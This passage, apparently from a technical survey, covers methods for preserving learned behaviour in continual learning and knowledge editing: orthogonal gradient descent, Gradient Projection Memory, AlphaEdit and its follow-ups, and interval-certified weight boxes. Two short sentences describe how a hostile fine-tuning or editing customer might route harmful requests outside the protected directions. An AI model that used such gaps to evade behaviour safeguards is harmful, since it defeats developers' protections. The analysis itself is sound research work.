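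Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, prove that under two assumptions OGD forgets nothing about its stored examples. Let f_k be the network after task k and f_τ the network after some later task τ. For every training example x from task k whose gradient is in the memory,

f_τ(x) = f_k(x)

The statement explicitly assumes that the memory contains the example's gradient. It also relies on the network being in the neural tangent kernel regime. The neural tangent kernel takes two inputs and returns the dot product of the gradients of the network's output at those inputs. In the limit of infinitely wide layers, and with certain losses, these gradients stay constant during training, so the kernel also stays constant and the network is linear in its weights.

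If the network is linear in its weights, the Taylor expansion stops after the first-order term, so the output on x changes by exactly ∇f(x) · (θ_τ − θ_k). The total weight change θ_τ − θ_k is a sum of projected steps, each perpendicular to ∇f(x), so the dot product is zero and the output doesn't change. This holds for any number of later tasks, any distance moved and any new data. It fails in the small network because the change in output there includes the term ΔaΔb, which doesn't appear when a network is linear in its weights.

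The theorem covers only the stored training examples and any input whose gradient is a combination of stored ones. It also covers only the outputs whose gradients are stored. Bennani and colleagues consider the version that stores only the correct class's gradient. In a classifier with ten outputs, this keeps the correct class's score constant but lets the other nine rise above it, so the prediction can still change. Protecting the prediction would require storing the gradients of all ten outputs.

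For new inputs from an old task, Bennani and colleagues prove a separate bound on OGD's expected loss that holds with a chosen probability. The corresponding bound for ordinary gradient descent has an extra term for forgetting. Both bounds include a sum over all tasks that grows when successive tasks are dissimilar, so even in the kernel regime the guarantee for unseen inputs can weaken as training goes on.

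### When the kernel moves

Real networks have finite width, and their gradients change during training. To measure how much this matters, Bennani and colleagues built a variant called OGD+, which keeps some old examples and, at the end of each task, recomputes their gradients and adds them to the memory. They trained on 15 tasks for each kind of digit, 20 for the photographs in CIFAR-100 and 10 for CUB200, a set of bird pictures. Forgetting is the average drop in accuracy on earlier tasks, in percentage points.

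| Dataset | Weights per training example in a task | Forgetting with OGD | Forgetting with OGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled digits | 2 | 9.7 | 6.0 |
| Rotated digits | 2 | 17.8 | 8.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 28 | 20.9 | 21.6 |
| CUB200 | 1,166 | 13.0 | 12.9 |

On the digits, where the network had few weights for the amount of data, refreshing the gradients removed between a third and a half of the forgetting. This is good evidence that outdated gradients contribute substantially to forgetting. Refreshing made no difference on the other two datasets, which Bennani and colleagues attribute to gradients changing less in networks with more spare weights.

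But if the gradients were steady, the theorem's main assumption nearly held, and OGD still lost 13 points on the birds and 21 on the photographs. The most likely explanation is the limited memory, since the theorem covers only the stored examples, while accuracy depends on all the others too. This fits a separate experiment in which the loss of training accuracy on the memorized examples shrank as the network became wider, as the theorem predicts. On CUB200, where the theory should apply best, OGD averaged 57.9% accuracy, while EWC, which has no such theorem, averaged 62.2%.

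### Memory and free directions

Protecting every output takes a lot of storage. For 1,000 examples with ten outputs each, in a network with a million 4-byte weights, the stored gradients take 1,000 × 10 × 1,000,000 × 4 bytes, or 40 GB. Keeping only the correct class's gradient reduces this to 4 GB, with the drawback described above. In a model with 7 billion weights, a single gradient takes 28 GB. Bennani and colleagues had to use smaller networks for their experiments on photographs and bird images because OGD would not otherwise fit in memory.

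Each gradient that OGD stores also permanently removes one dimension from the space of permitted updates, unless it is a linear combination of earlier ones. The 2019 digit network had about 89,000 weights, so at 200 gradients per task it could learn more than 400 tasks before running out of dimensions. But protecting every output on MNIST's 60,000 training images, with ten outputs each, would take 600,000 gradients for a single task. That is far more than the network has dimensions, so it could leave no permitted update at all. The theorem is therefore most useful for networks with many more weights than outputs to protect.

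Learning can also stall long before the dimensions run out, because it depends on how much of the new task's gradient lies outside the protected directions. In the example with f(1) = 4, a single stored vector blocked learning completely.

### Gradient Projection Memory

Saha and colleagues' Gradient Projection Memory (GPM) protects the inputs to each layer instead of the gradients of the final outputs. A layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, so if a change ΔW satisfies ΔW x = 0, the layer's response to x stays exactly the same, however large the change is. Later methods for editing facts in language models also rely on this condition.

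After each task, GPM runs a random sample of the training examples through the network and collects the inputs that reach each layer. A singular value decomposition sorts the directions in this collection by how much of the data they account for. GPM keeps the smallest number of directions that reaches a chosen share of the total, such as 95% or 99%, as the columns of a matrix M. For later tasks, it replaces the layer's loss gradient G with

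G − G M Mᵀ

A layer then gives the same output as before for any input that lies entirely within the stored directions. If this holds at the first layer, the second layer receives the same input as before, and so on through the network, so the final output is unchanged. OGD's theorem assumes that the network is linear in its weights, but this argument does not. The rest of the network must stay fixed, including any biases. Saha and colleagues used layers without biases and trained the normalization settings on the first task only.

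GPM achieves this exactness but also blocks many harmless changes. In the small network, each layer receives a single number, 1 for the first and 2 for the second, so each has only one input direction. Protecting that direction in both layers freezes a and b. GPM would keep f(1) at 6 but could never learn h(1) = 4, although the weights (4, 1.5) satisfy both tasks.

On the ten shuffled-digit tasks, GPM used about 400 times less memory than OGD, trained in 245 seconds instead of 1,658, and reached an average accuracy of 93.9%, compared with 82.6% for OGD. The table shows GPM's results on all four benchmarks. On the last three benchmarks, each task had its own output layer, and the projection did not apply to that layer.

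| Benchmark | Tasks | GPM accuracy | Average change on old tasks | Accuracy when training on all tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled digits | 10 | 93.9% | −3 points | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 72.5% | 0 | 79.6% |
| miniImageNet | 20 | 60.4% | 0 | 69.5% |
| Five different datasets | 5 | 91.2% | −1 point | 91.5% |

GPM's zero measured forgetting was a strong result for 2021, but it finished seven points below joint training on CIFAR-100 and nine points below on miniImageNet. Since it forgot almost nothing on either dataset, the gap must come mostly from learning each task less well to begin with.

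GPM runs out of directions faster than OGD, because a layer with 100 inputs has only 100 of them. After five dissimilar datasets, GPM had blocked 78% of the gradient space. Saha and colleagues say that once the memory is full, no new learning is possible. Lowering the share of the data that GPM has to cover leaves more room for learning but protects less of each old input. The error is ΔW times the part of x outside the stored directions, so it grows with the size of the weight change. On the shuffled digits, GPM had to cover 95% of the data in the first layer and 99% in the others.

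These experiments measured accidental forgetting. If a customer uploaded hostile data to a company's fine-tuning service, GPM would still protect old outputs exactly, but only for inputs whose activations stay within the stored directions at every layer. The customer could look for a way to word a harmful request so that its activations fall partly outside those directions.

### Projection in large language models

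OGD and GPM both use data from the old task. Developers who fine-tune a language model usually want to preserve what it learned in pretraining, but they often don't have the pretraining data. Recent methods differ mainly in what they use instead.

Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues (2025), in *Sculpting Subspaces*, use the weights themselves. Singular value decomposition writes a weight matrix as a sum of terms, each of which responds to one input pattern and produces one output pattern with a certain strength. The method treats the strongest terms as the old knowledge. With U and V for their output and input patterns, it replaces the gradient G with

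G − U Uᵀ G V Vᵀ

Nayak and colleagues report that their method's average accuracy on T5-Large and LLaMA-2 7B was up to 7% higher than that of O-LoRA, an earlier method that gives each task its own small set of added weights and keeps these sets perpendicular to one another. They also report almost no forgetting.

The formula doesn't give GPM's guarantee, because it removes only the part of an update that connects a strong input pattern to a strong output pattern. An update can still change the output for a strong input pattern, as long as the change lies among the weak output patterns. The choice of directions also relies on a correlation that earlier work found between large singular values and high curvature of the loss. Nayak and colleagues support this choice by showing that deleting many of the weakest terms hardly affects performance. But deleting a weak term changes the matrix only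 slightly, and training can change it much more by making that term strong.

Another substitute is text that the model generates. In *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) train a prompt that makes the original model produce the text that the next update would damage most. They then estimate a gradient from that text and remove the part of the new update that conflicts with the gradient. They fine-tuned six models of 2 to 9 billion weights on 15 tasks in sequence and tested general knowledge with questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam. For Gemma2-9B, accuracy on the science and mathematics questions fell by 11.5 points with LoRA, which trains small low-rank additions to the weight matrices, by 10.3 with O-LoRA and by only 0.9 with the new method. Projection accounts for part of the method's benefit.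 In Qwen3-4B, leaving out the step that removes the conflict raised the accuracy loss from 0.7 to 3.0 points. The method also has a component other than projection, which trains the model to match the original's internal representations on the generated text.

In the same experiment, Wang and colleagues also make each update perpendicular to the stored gradients of earlier fine-tuning tasks, and describe the result as "absolute zero interference". Scores on those tasks still fell by 4.4 to 10.5 points, depending on the model and task order. The dot products are zero, but this guarantees little because the stored vectors are loss gradients for whole tasks. They leave out most of what could change on single examples, and they go out of date as the weights move.

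A public collection of text can also substitute for the missing data. *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* adapts GPM's idea into a score, the average squared change that an update would cause in a layer's outputs on that text. It uses the score before training to choose which singular vectors may change, then trains those without any projection. The score is useful only to the extent that the public text represents the behavior the developer cares about.

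None of these substitutes creates more room for new tasks. *FOGO* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) reduces the storage problem by compressing past update directions with a random projection, which approximately preserves the distances between them. The paper tests this on models as large as LLaVA-7B, which answers questions about images. For long sequences of tasks without old data, it uses a different version that stores a full set of protected directions for each layer. It reports that this version outperforms GPM with a similar amount of memory. This version can protect at most half of a layer's dimensions, so the network can always keep learning, but if the old tasks need more than half, some of the directions they need are left unprotected.

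## AlphaEdit: editing facts inside a null space

Facts go out of date, and retraining a whole language model to correct a few of them takes a lot of computation. Knowledge editing instead calculates a change to a few weight matrices that replaces one stored fact with another. Each edit can also damage other facts and skills, and the damage can build up over thousands of edits. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tried to prevent this by using the condition behind Gradient Projection Memory, that a weight change multiplied by a protected input must give zero.

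### Facts as keys and values

Each block of a language model contains a feed-forward layer with two weight matrices. The first matrix and an activation function turn the layer's input into a long vector k. The second matrix, W, turns k into the output v = Wk, which the model adds to its running representation of the text. Editing methods treat W as a lookup table, where the key k encodes a subject and a relation, such as "The latest Olympic Game" and "was held in", and the value v encodes the answer, such as "Paris".

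Before editing facts, researchers find the layers that matter for recalling them. They add noise to the model's representation of the subject, then restore the original values one layer at a time to see where the right answer returns. In Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit changes layers 4 to 8. Gradient descent finds a value v₁ that makes the model give the new answer, and AlphaEdit then calculates a change D to the matrix W so that (W + D)k₁ is close to v₁.

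Many weight changes would achieve this, and they differ in what else they alter. MEMIT, an earlier method, uses a penalty to choose among them. It collects the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix K₀, then minimizes the error on the new facts plus the change in the layer's outputs for K₀. Like the penalty in elastic weight consolidation, this one discourages such changes but doesn't rule them out. AlphaEdit replaces it with a projection.

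### The exact claim

If DK₀ = 0, then

(W + D)K₀ = WK₀ + DK₀ = WK₀

The layer's output is exactly the same as before for every key in K₀. This holds regardless of the size of D, so D can be as large as the new facts require.

To find such changes, AlphaEdit computes the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. If an eigenvector u has eigenvalue zero, then |K₀ᵀu|² = uᵀK₀K₀ᵀu = 0, so u is perpendicular to every key. These eigenvectors span the null space. With them as the columns of U, the projection matrix is P = UUᵀ, and any change of the form D = ΔP satisfies DK₀ = 0. AlphaEdit chooses the Δ that minimizes

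‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖² + λ‖ΔP‖²

Here K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and target values of the new facts, and Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits. The second term discourages changes to earlier edits, but only K₀ has exact protection. The third term penalizes the size of the change, with λ = 1 in the published formula.

### A layer with two inputs

Suppose a layer has two inputs, one output and weights W = (6, 2). The protected key is (1, 0), which gives 6. The fact to edit has the key (1, 1), which gives 8, and the new answer requires 3. The weight change D must be perpendicular to (1, 0), so it has the form (0, d). If we ignore the size penalty, d = −5 makes the weights (6, −3), so the edited key gives 3 and the protected key still gives 6. Even d = −5,000 would leave the protected output at 6. But if the fact to edit had the key (2, 0), no permitted change could alter its output.

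Now replace the protected key with two keys, (1, 0.05) and (1, −0.05). K₀K₀ᵀ then has eigenvalues 2 and 0.005. Neither is zero, so only D = 0 satisfies DK₀ = 0, and an exact method could not edit anything. AlphaEdit treats eigenvalues below 0.01 as zero, so it would still permit D = (0, −5):

| Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), edited | 8 | 3 |
| (1, 0.05), protected | 6.1 | 5.85 |
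| (1, −0.05), protected | 5.9 | 6.15 |
| (1, 0.5), not in K₀ | 7 | 4.5 |

The protected outputs now change a little, and the output for a key outside K₀ changes a lot. If AlphaEdit treats eigenvalues up to ε as zero, the permitted changes satisfy

‖DK₀‖ ≤ √ε ‖D‖

because ‖DK₀‖² is the trace of DK₀K₀ᵀDᵀ, and D has components only along eigenvectors with eigenvalues of at most ε. In the example, √0.005 × 5 ≈ 0.35, which is exactly the combined change in the two protected outputs. With an approximate null space, the size of D therefore matters after all.

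### Results from 2,000 to 10,000 edits

Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit by making 2,000 edits, in batches of 100, from CounterFact, a dataset of edits that replace true facts with false ones. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and generalization is the same share for reworded prompts. Specificity is the share of prompts about related subjects for which the true answer remains more probable than the false one from the edit.

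| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Before editing | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |
| GPT-J | Before editing | 16.2% | 18.6% | 83.1% |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.6% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.8% | 96.4% | 75.5% |

AlphaEdit did better than MEMIT on every measure, and Llama 3's scores on six general language tasks held steady through 3,000 edits. But specificity on Llama 3 8B fell by more than 21 points, so the edits affected many facts they should not have changed.

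*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) closely reproduced these scores with the original code and then continued to 10,000 edits. The table gives efficacy.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT2-XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

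Efficacy compares only two answers, so random choice would score 50%. All four models scored about that after 5,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J's odd recovery is real. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) reports 95.9% for AlphaEdit on GPT-J after 5,000 edits, using a stricter test that counts an edit as successful only if the new answer is the most probable of all. Suresh and Hariharan's 48.3% for GPT-J may therefore be an error in their run.

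The failure on Llama 3 8B is better established. Liu and colleagues measured 0% after 5,000 edits made one at a time. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports 66.8% after 10,000 edits in batches of 100. In the same test, AlphaEdit reached 94.1% on Qwen2.5-7B, so how many edits a model can take depends heavily on the model.

Although the edits only replaced facts, they also damaged other abilities. For Llama 3 8B, Suresh and Hariharan report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. Over 10,000 edits, the score on the MMLU exam fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1, and the score on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. The score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that merely sound unsafe, held until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply.

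The proof does not rule out this damage because the null space is approximate, K₀ leaves out many keys, and an unchanged response at one layer does not guarantee an unchanged answer from the model.

### The approximate null space

Liu and colleagues point out that K₀K₀ᵀ usually has full rank, so the true null space contains only the zero vector. A key in Llama 3 8B has 14,336 entries, and 100,000 varied keys can easily span that many dimensions. AlphaEdit can make edits only because it treats small eigenvalues as zero.

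Knowledge leakage is the total change in the layer's outputs for K₀, ‖(W + D)K₀ − WK₀‖. It is zero in AlphaEdit's exact theory, but over 2,000 edits on Llama 3 8B it kept growing and was often larger than MEMIT's. MEMIT has no projection, but it penalizes leakage in every direction. AlphaEdit omits that penalty because the projection was supposed to make it unnecessary.

### What the projection contributes

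In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined AlphaEdit's projection matrix, P. On Llama 3 8B, only a few dozen directions had eigenvalues above the default cutoff. AlphaEdit removes those directions from each edit and leaves thousands of others free, so P is almost the identity matrix and has little effect on the edit. When they switched the projection off and kept the size penalty, efficacy, generalization and specificity barely changed over most of the range of λ.

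The size penalty mattered much more. At λ = 0.00001, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude over the sequence of edits, and performance collapsed. At 0.001 and above, the updates stayed bounded, and the exact value made little difference. Between 0.001 and 1, the average of the three scores varied by 0.8 points on Llama 3, 1.6 on Qwen2.5 and 0.4 on Olmo 3.

Another of their tests supports this conclusion. After 1,000 edits on Llama 3 8B, a plain size penalty with no projection averaged 87.71 on the three editing scores, and AlphaEdit averaged 87.73. The projection may still help methods that control the size of updates less well, because Fang and colleagues found that adding it to three other methods improved editing scores by 28% on average and the edited models' general abilities by 43%. Yang and colleagues' test is better evidence about AlphaEdit itself, because it changes only the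 projection. But it covered only the three editing scores, so the projection could still protect other abilities.

A lower cutoff makes the projection stronger because it protects more directions. As Yang and colleagues lowered it, specificity rose, but efficacy and generalization fell sharply because the removed directions also carried information that the edits needed. In the two-input example, a cutoff below 0.005 protects both keys fully, so no edit is possible. The size penalty has a similar tradeoff. With λ = 1, D shrinks to (0, −2.5), which halves the leakage but lowers the edited output from 8 to only 5.5, instead of to 3.

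### Keys outside the sample

Even an exact null space protects only the keys in K₀ and their linear combinations. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Moir* that Wikipedia is a poor sample of what a modern model can do, because it contains little code, step-by-step mathematics or conversation. They replaced it with 100,000 texts generated by the model itself, each continuing from a single random token for up to 256 tokens, and used the keys from these texts to form the new K₀. The random token helps because more than half of OLMo-2's texts opened with a chat-formatting marker when it generated from its usual start marker alone.

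How well Qwen3-8B could do arithmetic after editing depended heavily on the choice of sample. Before editing, it solved 88.2% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After 20,000 AlphaEdit edits in one batch, it solved 10.9% with the Wikipedia sample and 79.9% with its own text. After 5,000 edits in sequence, the figures were 0.2% and 56.6%. General knowledge, measured by MMLU, stayed close to its original level even with the Wikipedia sample, so testing general knowledge alone would not have revealed the damage.

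The developers of OLMo-2 published its training data, so Kwon and colleagues could compare a third sample, drawn from the original pretraining mixture. They made 2,000 edits with MEMIT, which uses the same K₀. HumanEval tests a model's ability to write computer programs.

| Source of K₀ | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Programming (HumanEval) | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 77.3% | 39.0% | – |
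| Wikipedia | 35.1% | 14.0% | 82.9% |
| Pretraining mixture | 48.5% | 23.7% | 78.7% |
| The model's own text | 48.3% | 26.8% | 76.7% |

Both broader samples preserved more but somewhat reduced editing success, and the model still lost well over a third of its mathematics score. Part of the benefit in the AlphaEdit tests could also come from the cutoff, which Kwon and colleagues tuned for each model.

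Editing one fact about a subject puts other facts about that subject at particular risk, because editing methods usually take the key at the last token of the subject's name, where different facts can have similar keys. RippleEdits tests whether an edit leaves these other facts intact. On Olmo 3 7B, Yang and colleagues measured a specificity of 33.4% for AlphaEdit after 1,000 edits. A method whose edits succeeded only 6.9% of the time scored 82.6%, which suggests that AlphaEdit's edits caused most of the loss.

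All of this damage was accidental, but a customer who chose which facts to edit could look for facts whose keys overlap with those of a behavior that K₀ omits.

### From one layer to the whole model

A model's answer depends on every token in the prompt, and each token produces its own key at each edited layer. As with Gradient Projection Memory, the answer stays the same if all these keys lie in the span of K₀ and the null space is exact. If one key falls outside that span, the attention layers pass the resulting change on to later tokens. Layers 5 to 8 may then receive keys that differ from those in K₀, which came from the original model. This can happen when a prompt mentions an edited subject and then asks about something else.

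High efficacy doesn't show that an edited model can still write normally. Generating text is a harder test than comparing two answers, because each new token becomes part of the next input. Suresh and Hariharan found that the edited models wrote incoherent text, even though their efficacy, generalization and specificity matched the published figures. Fixing a likely error in the text-generation code helped the unedited models but not the edited ones. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether AlphaEdit or a remaining error in the code caused the incoherence.

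Whether an edit works also depends on the rest of the network. On Gemma-2 2B, efficacy reached only 45.3% after 2,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan suspect a normalization layer that rescales the feed-forward output before the model adds it to its running representation. Such a layer doesn't affect the identity (W + D)K₀ = WK₀, but it can prevent the edit from producing its intended output. Editing also failed on Phi-3, with an efficacy of 48.9%, but that result is hard to interpret because the unedited model already scored 46.4%.

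### Repairs

Protecting earlier edits while making new ones, as the Kₚ term does, is the most effective repair with good evidence. In Liu and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 8B, efficacy after 2,000 single edits was 0% without such a term and 95.6% with it. The term also preserved general knowledge: the MMLU score was 10.0 without it and 59.8 with it. Liu and colleagues prove that the term makes the total weight change smaller, provided that no two updates point in opposing directions. Without it, edits with overlapping keys repeatedly push the weights in the same direction.

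BetaEdit also restores MEMIT's penalty on leakage inside the projected space and recalculates the projection every 1,000 edits so that it covers earlier edits as well. All the methods in this comparison protected earlier edits and made one edit at a time. The table gives efficacy under the stricter criterion.

| Model | Edits | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5,000 | 87.1% | 0% | 89.0% |
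| Llama 3 8B | 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 5,000 | 85.3% | 0% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 78.5% |
| GPT-J | 5,000 | 74.5% | 95.9% | 96.6% |
| GPT-J | 10,000 | 27.2% | 82.6% | 86.0% |

On Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-4B, removing either of BetaEdit's two changes reduced efficacy to 0% by 5,000 edits. With both changes, Llama 3 did not collapse. Its MMLU score was still 57.4 after 10,000 edits, but the share of unrelated facts it answered correctly fell from 21.8% to 10.2%. Protecting earlier edits works much less well when edits share keys. When Liu and colleagues took each key from the last word of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", efficacy on Llama 3 was 54.7% after 300 edits and 0% after 2,000, even with protection for earlier edits. They expect a similar problem when several edits concern the same subject.

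FisherEdit replaces the projection with the diagonal Fisher penalty from elastic weight consolidation. After 1,000 edits, its average of the three scores was 88.8 on Llama 3 (87.7 for AlphaEdit), 79.2 on Qwen2.5 (76.8) and 84.1 on Olmo 3 (82.7). These gains are modest, but the lead on Llama 3 held in all three repeated runs with shuffled edits. Preparation took 18 minutes instead of almost 11 hours. FisherEdit gives no exact guarantee for any key, and Yang and colleagues tested it only up to 1,000 edits, a range in which AlphaEdit also works well.

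Wang and colleagues also replace the projection with penalties, in a method called RLSEdit, and prove a bound on the leakage:

‖K₀(W_T − W₀)‖ ≤ (1/μ) Σ ‖R_t‖

Their notation puts keys in rows, so K₀ comes first. W₀ and W_T are the weights before editing and after T batches of edits, μ sets the strength of the penalty on leakage, and R_t is how far the layer's outputs are from the targets of batch t before the update. The bound doesn't require an exact null space, as AlphaEdit's identity does, but it allows some leakage and grows as edits accumulate. After 10,000 edits on Llama 3 8B, RLSEdit's efficacy was 89.9%, compared with 66.8% for AlphaEdit. On Qwen2.5-7B, the two were nearly equal, at 94.5% and 94.1%, and AlphaEdit had slightly better specificity. The bound applies to the same sample of keys at the same layer, so it doesn't cover omitted keys or the model's final answers.

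## Certified regions of weight space

Certified regions can give a guarantee about the final outputs of an ordinary network, whereas orthogonal gradient descent has a proof only for networks that are linear in their weights, and AlphaEdit's identity covers one layer at a time. The trainer finds a region of weight space, proves that every weight setting in it meets the behavior specification, and moves the weights back into the region whenever a later update takes them outside it.

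If c stays at 0 in the small network and a and b each move by at most 0.1 from 2 and 3, then f(1) = ab stays between 1.9 × 2.9 = 5.51 and 2.1 × 3.1 = 6.51, whatever the training data. These bounds hold because both weights stay positive. If a new task requires f(1) = 4, training lowers the weights until they reach 1.9 and 2.9. Clipping then resets any weight that leaves its range to the nearest end of that range, so f(1) stays at 5.51.

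This region is a box, with a separate range for each weight. Boxes are easy to store and check, but they exclude many good solutions. The weights a = 4 and b = 1.5 also give f(1) = 6, and they satisfy the second task from the section on orthogonal gradient descent, h(1) = 4. But any box that contains both (2, 3) and (4, 1.5) also contains (4, 3), where f(1) = 12. A certified box around (2, 3) therefore can't contain the solution that satisfies both tasks.

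### Interval bound propagation

A box with n weights has 2ⁿ corners, far too many to check in a real network. Interval bound propagation instead computes a lower and an upper bound for every value in the network, one layer at a time. If a layer's weights have centers W and half-widths R, and its inputs have centers x and half-widths r, its outputs lie within

Wx ± (|W|r + R|x| + Rr)

We can then apply an activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU, to both bounds. In the small network, the first layer's output lies between 1.9 and 2.1. The formula gives 6 ± (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.01) for the second layer, or 5.49 to 6.51. The true minimum is 5.51, so the bounds are slightly too wide but still valid. The calculation takes at most about four times as long as running the network normally.

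A classifier's worst case on an example combines the lower bound on the correct class's score with the upper bounds on all the others. If the correct class still has the highest score, every weight setting in the box classifies that example correctly. The share of tested examples that meet this condition is the certified accuracy, and accuracy on the full set of tested examples can't fall below it anywhere in the box.

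The bounds can be much too wide, because interval arithmetic doesn't track how values depend on each other. Suppose a hidden unit h lies between 1 and 2 and the two class scores are 3h and 2h. The first class always scores higher, but the intervals for the scores are 3 to 6 and 2 to 4, which overlap, so the method can't certify the example. *BARRIER* (2026), which uses interval arithmetic to limit side effects when a model unlearns a concept, describes how this extra width builds up over repeated steps, a problem called the wrapping effect.

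Depth makes the problem worse. Suppose every layer has 100 inputs and weights of size 0.1, some positive and some negative. If we ignore the activation functions, an uncertainty of ±0.01 in each input becomes ±0.1 after one layer, ±1 after two and ±10 after three. Independent random errors would mostly cancel and stay near 0.01, but the bound must cover the case where they all add up. Uncertainty in an early layer's weights grows through every later layer, so those weights can be allowed only a tiny range. For this reason, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect early layers in deep networks to be almost frozen, with most of the room for change in the last layers.

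Tighter bounds may not fully solve this. Without using interval arithmetic, Lanzillotta and Hofmann measured the share of weight directions in a layer that leave a digit classifier's outputs unchanged on a given dataset. In the second layer, that share fell from 79.9% in a network with two hidden layers to zero in one with five. Early layers in deeper networks therefore seem to have less room to change without affecting the outputs, even when loose bounds play no part in the measurement.

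### InterContiNet

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) uses interval bounds in a method called InterContiNet. The method gives each weight a center and a radius, and learns each task in two phases. First it trains the centers with the ordinary loss, keeping them inside the previous task's box. Then it fixes the centers, sets each radius as large as the previous box allows, and shrinks the radii until the certified accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the ordinary training accuracy.

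Each box lies inside the previous one, so a guarantee for an early task still holds during all later ones. In one experiment on pictures of clothing, the network reached 95.3% accuracy on the first task. The threshold was 95% of that accuracy, so accuracy on the first task could never fall below about 90.5%.

This guarantee covers only the training images. The program uses running averages over recent batches to determine when to stop shrinking the box, so a strict certificate requires checking the final box on the whole training set. The method can't handle batch normalization, a common component that rescales values using running statistics, because later training will change those statistics in ways that can't be predicted.

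The table gives average accuracy over five two-class tasks at the end of training. In the first setting, the network knows which pair of classes an image comes from. In the others it doesn't, and it must choose either between two labels shared by all pairs or among all ten classes. LwF (Learning without Forgetting) trains the new network to match the old one's outputs on the new data. The last column shows the fraction of each task's training accuracy that InterContiNet aimed to guarantee.

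| Dataset and setting | EWC | LwF | InterContiNet | Training on all tasks together | Fraction guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pair known | 97.0% | 97.0% | 98.9% | 99.7% | 0.9 |
| MNIST, two shared labels | 76.9% | 82.8% | 77.8% | 99.0% | 0.8 |
| MNIST, ten classes | 18.9% | 49.4% | 40.7% | 98.5% | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, pair known | 67.3% | 93.0% | 72.6% | 93.1% | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, two shared labels | 70.3% | 77.0% | 69.5% | 90.5% | 0.1 |
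| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 11.8% | 13.9% | 19.1% | 82.7% | 0.1 |

On MNIST the guarantees are meaningful, but in the ten-class result, preserving the first task left little room to learn the rest. If the network kept about 79% accuracy on the first pair of digits, as its threshold implies, it averaged only about 31% on the other four pairs.

On CIFAR-10 the guarantees are close to worthless. A guarantee of a tenth of the training accuracy is at most 10%, while guessing between two classes scores 50%. The certificate does not explain the measured accuracies. The method was also hard to tune, and the learning rates for the radii ranged from 1,000 on one MNIST setting to 10⁻²⁰ on one CIFAR-10 setting.

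### Searching for a large box

InterContiNet shrinks a box until it is safe. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead look for the largest safe region. They define a locally invariant domain as a connected region that contains the current weights and in which every setting keeps the expected score on the old task at or below δ. Finding the largest such region of any shape is intractable, so they search over boxes and maximize

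size of box + λ (δ − average worst-case score)

The worst-case scores come from interval bound propagation. The search uses a primal-dual method, alternating between adjusting the box to increase the objective and adjusting λ, which rises when the box breaks the specification and falls when the box satisfies it with a margin. Accuracy changes in jumps, so gradient methods can't optimize it directly. The search instead uses a smooth substitute based on the predicted probabilities, and a final check measures certified accuracy itself.

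In the small network, suppose f(1) must stay between 5.6 and 6.4. The largest box centered on (2, 3) allows changes of up to 0.066 in a and 0.098 in b. The range for b is wider because changing b affects the output less.

The largest box is often not the most useful. The search tends to widen the ranges of weights that hardly affect the output and leave narrow ranges for the weights the next task needs. In one run, the boxes that allowed the best learning of a second task appeared early, even though box size was still growing after 1,000 steps. The program therefore saves boxes during the search, certifies each, and projects updates onto whichever is closest or gives the lowest loss on the new data.

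Some data from the next task helps much more. In the ten-class digit setting, the ordinary search left only enough room for 20% accuracy on the second task. Using a small sample of future data to choose which weights to free, and freezing the other 82.5%, raised this to 73%. Without future data, the best result was 39%, and it varied widely between runs. A developer who knows roughly what a model will learn next can therefore get a much more useful certificate, but many developers lack that knowledge.

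For several tasks, the trainer computes a box for each and keeps their intersection, taking the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound for each weight. The intersection always contains the current weights, because each new box does, but it can only shrink as tasks are added. A trainer who keeps some old data can avoid this by computing a new box around the current weights that is safe for all the tasks.

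### The sampling correction

A certificate computed on a sample needs the Hoeffding margin from the first section to cover new inputs. With 1,000 examples and a 5% chance of error, the margin is about 0.039, so guaranteeing 90% accuracy on new inputs requires a certified accuracy of at least 93.9% on the sample. Chebyshev's inequality, which Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also give, can require a margin of 0.071.

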